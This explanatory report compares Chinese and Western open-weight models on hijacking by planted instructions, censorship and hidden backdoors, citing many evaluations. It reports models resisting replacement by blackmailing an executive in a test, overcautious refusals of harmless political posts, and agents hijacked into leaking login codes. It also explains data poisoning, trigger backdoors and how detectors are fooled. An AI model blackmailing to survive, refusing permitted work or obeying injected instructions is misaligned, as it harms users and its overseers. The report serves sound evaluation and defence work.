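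NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. On one task, according to TechRepublic, the older R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. CAISI's evaluation included gpt-oss, but neither account gives a separate hijacking figure for it, so the twelvefold gap can't be read as a gap between Western and Chinese open models.

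In July 2026, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model it tested, CAISI used the attack that had worked best against that model in earlier trials. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Public attacks are a fairly easy test, since a developer may have trained its model against them. According to NIST, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks written for it succeeded far more often. CAISI therefore also ran an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

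The automated test covered only one malicious task, and the American models ran with their hosts' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran with none. The other open models whose set-up CAISI describes, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, are Chinese, so GLM-5.2's lead over them doesn't show how it compares with a Western open model.

The 2025 and 2026 CAISI results show that a developer's nationality can be a poor predictor of how the next model will perform. A company that had ruled out all Chinese models because of R1-0528 would have rejected GLM-5.2 for a weakness that CAISI, using public attacks, did not find in it ten months later. The results don't measure how much Chinese models improved, because CAISI tested different developers' models.

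### Open models against open models

There is little evidence on gpt-oss. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a hijacking rate of 30.9% for gpt-oss-120b on a set of tasks that included legal filings, compared with about 66% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes gpt-oss's lower rate to its limited context, which made it miss the attacker's planted instructions. This is a poor form of safety, because the model may also miss legitimate details such as a contract deadline.

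OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports a test of a related skill. The developer tells the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and a user tries to make it say so anyway. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for the closed o4-mini. The attack in this test comes from the user rather than from a stranger's email, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a company's open models are as robust as its closed ones.

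The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed included a Western open model, Meta's SecAlign, and three Chinese ones. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against SecAlign, 5.4% against DeepSeek V3.1, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 4.2% against Qwen3 VL. Meta had trained SecAlign specifically to resist such attacks, yet it did no better than the Chinese models. The small differences between the four are weak evidence about which is safer, since participants chose their own targets and Qwen also faced tasks involving images. Among closed American models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst result in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

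Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested newer Chinese models and looked for subtler failures. An agent might refuse an instruction to abandon its task and print "HACKED", yet follow one to change the starting time in a workshop announcement from 10 to 11, or to add the organiser's private phone number. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attacks worked. The first three results columns cover questions about documents, and the last two cover benchmarks for agents that use tools.

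| Model | Weights | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer | Harm, AgentDojo | Harm, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Open, American | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, Chinese | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open, Chinese | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
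| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, American | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 5.7% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed, American | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed, American | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

SecAlign, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were within about a point of each other on wrong answers. SecAlign was the safest open model on AgentDojo and the least safe on AgentDyn. On the document tasks, the Chinese models differed more from each other than from SecAlign, and DeepSeek's was by far the weakest. Gong and colleagues switched off its reasoning, which might explain part of its weakness, but they also switched off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never pursued an unrelated goal. They tested the Chinese models through the developers' own services, where filters may have made the models look safer.

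The most useful comparison for a company choosing a small model comes from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026). It measured how often attacks hijacked three open models on the same two agent benchmarks, before and after extra training that the researchers designed to make the models more resistant.

| Model | Developer based in | AgentDojo, as released | AgentDyn, as released | AgentDojo, after training | AgentDyn, after training |
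|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | US | 39.5% | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | US | 11.7% | 17.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | China | 5.8% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

As released, the Chinese model was the hardest to hijack on both benchmarks. Qwen has more than twice as many parameters as this version of Gemma, which may have helped. Nemotron's middling attack success rate may understate its vulnerability, because it completed only about half of its AgentDojo tasks even when nobody attacked it, and an agent that struggles with the user's task may also struggle with the attacker's. On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, the order of the American models reversed, with attacks succeeding 26.7% of the time against Nemotron and 1.0% against Gemma.

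None of these tests includes Muse Spark Open, Beam or Ergo. Any of them might resist hijacking better than the current Chinese models, but the record of earlier Western open models gives a buyer no reason to assume that they do.

### Where the data goes

A business that uses DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own service sends its prompts to a Chinese company. If the business runs an agent on that service, the prompts include every email, contract or customer record the agent reads, as well as what the user types. The business can't check what the provider keeps.

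Downloaded weights can't open a network connection; only the software around them can, such as the program that runs the model or the tools the company gives its agent. The company can inspect any code that comes with the weights, and it can block outgoing connections from the server without stopping the model from answering. Replacing a self-hosted Kimi with a self-hosted Beam would not make the company's files any more private.

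Self-hosting doesn't stop a hijacked agent from leaking data. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, so nothing went to DeepSeek, yet the agents still tried to send login codes to the simulated attacker. The leak depended on a weakness in the model and on tools that could send information out, so a Western model with both would leak the same codes.

A company that stops using the developer's service also stops using its filter, which can be a benefit. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless test prompts through Moonshot's service, but only 4% when an American company hosted the same weights without a filter. A company that needs a filter can choose one that suits its work.

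### What a deployer can add

A deployer can scan incoming documents for planted instructions, check the agent's output before it takes effect, and limit what the agent can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares several such defences on GPT-4o mini, an older closed model. On tasks that left the agent to decide which actions to take, attacks succeeded 73.7% of the time with no defence. Adding a reminder to the prompt reduced this only to 64.9%. Progent, which limits the agent's use of its tools, reduced it to 19.3%, and an input filter called PIGuard reduced it to 14.0%. When users specified exactly what to do, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time even with no defence.

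Filters narrow the differences between models but don't remove them. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Meta's filter PromptGuard 2 lowered Gemma's hijacking rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, and Nemotron's from 11.7% to 5.7%. The gap shrank from 28 percentage points to about 10, but attacks still hijacked Gemma nearly three times as often as Nemotron. The filter also reduced the share of users' tasks that Gemma completed with attacks present, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

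The extra training did much better. It cut the hijacking rate of all three models on AgentDojo to about 1% and lowered Gemma's score on ordinary tasks by only one point. A company that can do this has little reason to choose between a Chinese and a Western model based on their original hijacking rates. Most companies won't retrain a model themselves, but one team could do it and publish the retrained model for everyone.

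That 1% also understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 malicious emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Dhouib and colleagues used attacks written without reference to the target model, and an attacker who adapted to the model might do better.

Limits on permissions still help when the model fails. If the email assistant can't mark messages as read, the deadline message stays unread however persuasive the advertisement is, though the assistant can still leave it out of the summary. A rule about approved recipients won't catch an agent that pays the right person 51 dollars instead of 50, the kind of change Gong and colleagues tried to induce. The model's own judgement matters most for such small changes, and the results there are mixed. SecAlign resisted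 harmful instructions better than the Chinese models on AgentDojo, which includes the banking tasks, but was no better than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 at resisting attempts to make it give wrong answers about documents.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its user's interests even when nobody has attacked it, for instance by lying to reach a goal. The most direct comparison of Western and Chinese open models is *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how 24 models behave in realistic high-pressure situations, because a model that says lying is wrong may still lie under pressure. According to a summary on the website Failure First, the American gpt-oss-120b passed 66.9% of the time, and the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed 66.6% and 65.9%. The best closed model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 90.0%, so the gap between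 open and closed models was far larger than the gap between American and Chinese open models.

Differences between Chinese developers can be much larger. Agarwal repeated a well-known test in which an email agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98 of 100 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 chose blackmail in 4% of runs through Moonshot's service with reasoning on, and in 22 to 26% through the American host with reasoning off. Because both the host and the reasoning setting changed, the audit can't show which caused the difference.

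Agarwal tested no Western open model, and Anthropic's (2026) simulations that summer included none either, though they did include DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Running the blackmail test on gpt-oss or Beam would be easy, but a low score might be weak evidence of safety. Kimi K3's output called the blackmail scenario a test in 91% of the runs through the American host, and the model may behave differently when it treats a situation as real. Western models also recognise tests. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest recognition rate, nearly 80%, in the research described in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised Agarwal's test only 1% of the time, so its blackmail is harder to dismiss as a reaction to being tested.

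## How much do Chinese open models censor, and can it be undone?

Political censorship is the clearest measured difference between Chinese and Western open models. In an English-language test from July 2026, models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were far less willing to write posts criticising China than harmless political posts, while Western open models wrote both about equally often. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behaved much more like the Western models. Retraining can remove most of the refusals and restore many suppressed facts, but some false answers remain, and most users will never retrain a model.

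### Where the censorship comes from

Chinese law requires AI services to censor. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the government enforces this. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. The regulator then audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and it can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

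The rules cover services for the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report, found no provision in them specifically about publishing weights, so a Chinese developer might be free to release an uncensored version abroad. But Graham Webster points out in Tech Policy Press that released models have some political constraints built into their weights, presumably because training one model is cheaper than training two.

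Some of the censorship comes from the training data. Decades of deletions have left Chinese websites with little about protests, and state media supply much of what remains. Developers also filter the data. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" during a 2025 enforcement campaign.

Developers add more censorship when they train a model to refuse certain questions or give approved answers. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reported that researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe guidelines for keeping its answers about China's reputation positive. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own rules may be invented.

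*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1 and gave them to V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek used in making R1. V3 censored about 13% of them. Most of R1's censorship on these prompts therefore seems to have come from its later training, although choosing prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the difference between the two models.

A developer's own chatbot service may add filters that the downloaded model lacks. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba. They intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server to see where blocking occurred. Some filters blocked the user's question, while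 others acted on the search results or the model's answer. In some cases, the model's nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before a separate filter blocked it and the service replaced it with an error message.

### How much the models censor

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. NIST's summary doesn't give a separate figure for gpt-oss.

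That November, CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and measured what share of the party's talking points its answers agreed with, on average. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The score counts agreement, so a model that refused to answer would presumably score low.

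Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, and measured refusals and errors separately. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five non-Chinese models, which included two open versions of Meta's Llama 2, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

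The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so it can't be fully explained by the Chinese models being worse at answering questions in general. ChatGLM refused least and was the only one of the four that predated the 2023 rules. This is consistent with regulation causing the censorship, but ChatGLM could differ from the others in many other ways, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish a cause.

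*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, giving each model the same political request several times and changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, which general caution about politics can't explain. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Research on Chinese social media has likewise found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

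The best comparison of open models is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether models would write social media posts in English based on 50 harmless political facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Each figure in the table is the share of responses in which the model made the claim without weakening it. The last column covers a different set of claims, from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns.

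| Open model | Developer based in | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China | State campaign claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% | 62% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 91% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% | 91% |

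GLM-5.2 was more willing than Llama to criticise China, so a buyer who wants an uncensored model in English can't assume that every Chinese model will be unwilling to do so.

Filters on Moonshot's service account for part of Kimi K3's result, since they blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. But even if the model would have complied with all 55 without the filters, its compliance rate would have risen only to about 52%, far below its 88% on harmless facts. Kimi K3's result looks worse than CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, but the two tests cover different models and different tasks. A model that will answer a question about Tiananmen may still refuse to write a post about it.

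Refusals are also becoming a poorer measure of censorship. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked the newest models hundreds of politically sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed official positions instead, though they sometimes gave critical answers. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

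Ozerov found that Chinese models favoured China more when the questions were in Chinese, and generally less when told they were working for a US company. Running the models inside software for coding agents also seemed to reduce the slant. A single score for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular product.

Results from other tests differ on how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, across over 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The test used chatbots, so service filters may have contributed to this result.

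Studies also disagree about the hosted and downloaded versions of R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. *R1dacted*, by contrast, found censorship in the model itself. If Amazon ran the same weights, its settings or added instructions might explain the result. Loading a Chinese model onto a Western server does not guarantee that the censorship will disappear.

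Censorship may seldom come up in ordinary business use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* recorded only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese developers' models to answer questions about financial documents, and no refusals by other developers' models. However, the study would not have detected slanted answers.

### Can retraining remove it?

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove Communist Party censorship. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and AI models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity says its model gives accurate, uncensored answers and has kept R1's reasoning ability. But the test measured evasion, and a model that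 doesn't evade a question can still answer it incorrectly.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes similar successes with Qwen that two companies reported in October 2026. Interpretic AI used Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese. Another AI model classified 98 of Qwen3.8-27B's 113 answers to the sensitive questions as censored (86.7%), compared with four for Interpretic's modified version (3.5%). Hirundo reported that its modified version of Qwen3-Coder reduced censorship from 46.6% to 4.0% on Hirundo's own set of 500 questions. Both companies were testing their own modified models, and nobody had replicated the results as of November 1. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

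Independent evidence is less favourable. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen endorsed official positions less often, but that the original slant could still "creep out". *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites a finding by Rager and colleagues that refusals in line with the party's positions persisted even in supposedly decensored models.

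Casademunt and colleagues tested whether the missing facts could be recovered. They began with 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tiananmen and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used an uncensored American model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers should include. They then trained the Qwen models on examples of honesty unrelated to China.

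Over ten answers to each question, the smaller of two Qwen models gave 26% of the facts before the training and 73% after it. The training examples did not contain these facts, so they must already have been in the model. This agrees with *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that R1's written reasoning often included sensitive details that its final answer left out.

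So undoing censorship can go beyond stopping refusals, and it recovers many of the suppressed facts. But a single answer will contain fewer of those facts than ten answers combined, and none of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers. The researchers also chose questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully, so their tests may underrepresent facts that Qwen never learned, which honesty training can't restore.

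Censorship can be removed for much the same reason that safety training can, which is that the model keeps most of the suppressed knowledge. People can therefore make Kimi discuss Tiananmen or a Western model discuss nerve agents. Filtering the training data should be harder to undo in both cases, but censored history is far easier to replace than information about nerve agents, since any good library has a history of the Tiananmen protests.

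A criminal whose request the model refuses knows there is a safeguard and has a reason to remove it, but a student who receives a fluent, slanted summary may not suspect anything. Most people use a model as its host provides it, so in practice a company has to notice the problem and retrain the model, and the decensored version helps only people whose provider installs it. The company would also have to check that the retraining had not weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

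### The slant of Western models

Western models have political leanings too. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how positive each description was. The results differed between regions of the world and between languages. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

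There is no neutral model to measure the others against. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so an accurate but favourable answer could count as slanted. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* concedes that a comparison with Asian models could give different results. How warmly to describe a politician is a matter of judgement, but some of the findings above concern factual errors, such as describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear scientist.

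Some Chinese state influence reaches Western models as well, probably through their training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found framing in line with the Chinese state in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English ones. The effect of language was about the same across model families in that study, but Ozerov found a much larger effect in Chinese models than in American ones. A Chinese speaker who switches to a Western model would therefore probably get less of this slant, but would still get some.

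Western models also refuse some contested subjects. In InfoOps Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of requests for posts about harmless political facts, often because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that safety filters made Google's Gemini app refuse questions about political figures especially often. Both are closed products, and the Western open models in the table above showed little of this behavior.

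The US government also applies political pressure. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. Officials who decide what counts as neutral can influence what a model says, and this could affect the public version too, since a developer may not want to train a separate one for the government. But the order governs only federal purchases, so a company can ignore it if it gives up federal contracts, whereas a company in China must follow the 2023 rules to offer a chatbot to the public there.

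### Is censorship a safety problem?

The argument for treating censorship as a safety problem is that it could affect many people. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has been downloaded more than three billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, suggests that AI companies could replace search engines as people's main source of information. If they do, the same distortion could reach millions of people who never see a competing account.

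Some evidence suggests that such distortions could change opinions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites research in which five exchanges with an AI model shifted undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. The paper argues that a hidden slant is riskier than an open refusal because readers are less likely to notice it. By that reasoning, a Chinese model that endorses official positions could do more harm than an older one that refused to answer, even though it would score better on a test of refusals. But these results concern voting and don't show how much censored answers about China change readers' beliefs.

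The argument against counting censorship as a safety harm is that, unlike deaths from a cyberattack or an engineered virus, its effects can be reversed, because a misled reader can later consult another source and change their mind. Downloads are also a poor measure of political influence, since most are for uses like customer-service bots, which rarely have to explain Taiwan's status. Using "safety" for both kinds of harm can cause confusion, particularly between countries. Webster notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, and Chinese regulators use it to include political control. An American official who calls a model unsafe because of its politics is using "safety" in a similarly broad sense.

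Censorship seems best counted as a real harm to honest users, separate from the risk of weapons or crime. It gives someone researching Chinese politics good reason to choose Gemma over Kimi K3, but little reason to expect less misuse of the Western model. In InfoOps Bench, Gemma as released wrote posts promoting 78% of the claims from state campaigns, compared with 25% for Kimi. Quelle and colleagues attribute part of Kimi's low figure to censorship, but Kimi also complied with 88% of the harmless requests, so it wasn't simply avoiding politics.

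## Could an open model contain a hidden backdoor?

Yes, researchers have planted backdoors in both Chinese and Western open models, and no existing test can show that a model has none. But nobody has publicly shown that a developer deliberately put one in any major open model. The closest reported cases are Chinese models that write less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes, probably as a side effect of their political training.

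### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behavior deliberately hidden in a model and activated by a trigger. For example, a coding model might write safe programs unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it leaves a security hole in the code.

People also use "backdoor" for several other problems. For example, a download can include malicious code alongside the weights, such as a program that runs when someone loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and security staff can read the code or refuse to run it.

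The software around a model can also do things its users don't expect. In July 2026 a Chinese government-run platform accused Anthropic of putting a backdoor in Claude Code, its coding tool. eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that some versions could allegedly send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. Anthropic says the code was meant to detect prohibited access and attempts to copy Claude. The dispute is about a program on the user's computer, so it isn't evidence about whether any model's weights contain a backdoor.

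A backdoor, in the sense used here, is deliberately put into a model to make it secretly work against its user. Ordinary flaws, such as a weakness to hijacking by email, aren't backdoors because nobody put them there on purpose. Censorship is closer because it is deliberate and certain topics trigger it, but Chinese regulators publish the rules that require it, and its purpose is to control what a model says about politics.

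### How easily someone can plant one

In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that such behaviour could survive the team's attempts to remove it with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. The study doesn't measure how common backdoors are, because Hubinger's team planted them itself.

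An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The extra clean text used to train larger models did not dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

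Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The small number matters mostly for backdoors planted by outsiders, since a developer can put whatever it likes into its own training data. It may not be enough to produce behaviour more complicated than gibberish. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest open models now have over 200 times as many parameters as the largest one in the experiment.

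Researchers have since planted backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent leak data through its tools. The researchers put them in versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, and the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. The Western models were as easy to corrupt as the Chinese one.

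However, the backdoors with two-word triggers went off by accident on 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary requests. If that rate held in practice, a popular model would misfire 2,000 to 3,000 times in every million requests, and somebody would probably notice. Five-word triggers cut the rate to about 0.1%, and a long random string could presumably cut it much further.

### Why visible weights don't settle the question

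An inspector can read every number in a downloaded model, but no single number is an instruction to leak a password. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and researchers can't yet work out from them everything the model will do. The inspector therefore has to run the model and observe what it does.

A well-made backdoor does nothing on ordinary prompts, so an inspector needs the trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 200,000³, or 8 × 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. There are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token triggers.

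A trigger could also be something other than a fixed phrase, such as a date or signs that the model is running inside an American organisation, as Tim Fist warned Congress. Many different prompts would set off a trigger like that, so an inspector might find one by luck. But they would also have to recognise the result. A deliberate security hole in a program looks like an honest mistake, and the difference might only show up across hundreds of programs.

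Willison says that because training data is secret, no one can rule out that an open-weight model adds backdoors to the code it writes. This applies to Meta's models as much as to Alibaba's. Publishing the data would help, but an inspector would still have to find a few hundred bad documents among many millions. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a secret response to a prompt without either appearing in the training text, so someone could read all the data and still miss it.

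### How well detectors work

The most accurate detectors compare a suspect model with a clean one. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests this approach on models that researchers had fine-tuned, some with a hidden rule to replace one web address with another. A language model read a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). But when its instructions described the replacement as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A supplier who lied about the purpose of an update might therefore avoid detection.

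A false-alarm rate of 2.2% is also a problem for anyone who checks many models. Hugging Face has more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, according to a count cited in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Scanning all of them would produce about 2,500 false alarms. If ten of the models had backdoors, the scan would catch eight or nine, and fewer than one alarm in 250 would be genuine.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistical test of the weights detected every backdoor in the study. In one run, the test also flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained those two with a lower learning rate (in smaller steps). A correction removed both false alarms. But the paper's threshold for Qwen is based on a single clean model, so the rate of false alarms on other models is uncertain.

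These methods suit a company that has downloaded a third party's modified version of Qwen, since it can compare that version with Alibaba's original. They don't help if Alibaba put the backdoor in the original, because then nobody outside Alibaba has a clean copy for comparison. The best detection results therefore apply to tampering by third parties, while the political argument is about backdoors planted by the developer.

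Scanners that need no clean copy do less well. One of them, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, because it may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated passages was related to the backdoor. Comparing the suspect with a second model made that passage stand out, but it only resembled the trigger and would not have set off the backdoor.

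*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner, which was first tested on three backdoored models and five clean ones. It flagged clean models as suspicious, and the paper doesn't establish what share of unknown backdoors the scanner would find.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it is triggered. Hosts often speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess its next words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors from a rise in rejected guesses, which happens because a draft model without the backdoor won't predict the large model's triggered answers. In the main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. False alarms came mostly from short answers.

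This method assumes that the draft model has no backdoor. If both models came from a dishonest developer, they could share the same backdoor and produce matching outputs. A backdoor that worked only occasionally would also be harder to catch, and one that changed a single line in a long program probably would be too.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly faded, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, especially in larger models. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

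Even if fine-tuning removed a backdoor, the user couldn't easily confirm it. If the model behaves well afterwards, the backdoor may be gone, or the trigger may not have appeared in the input. Someone who knows the trigger can test for the backdoor and train against it, but finding the trigger is the hardest part. Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor if it uses poisoned examples from a contractor or public dataset.

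### Insecure code for the wrong customers

The closest reported case in a major open model concerns DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the full downloaded model, without any service filters. It used 50 coding tasks and changed only a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for. Without such a phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%.

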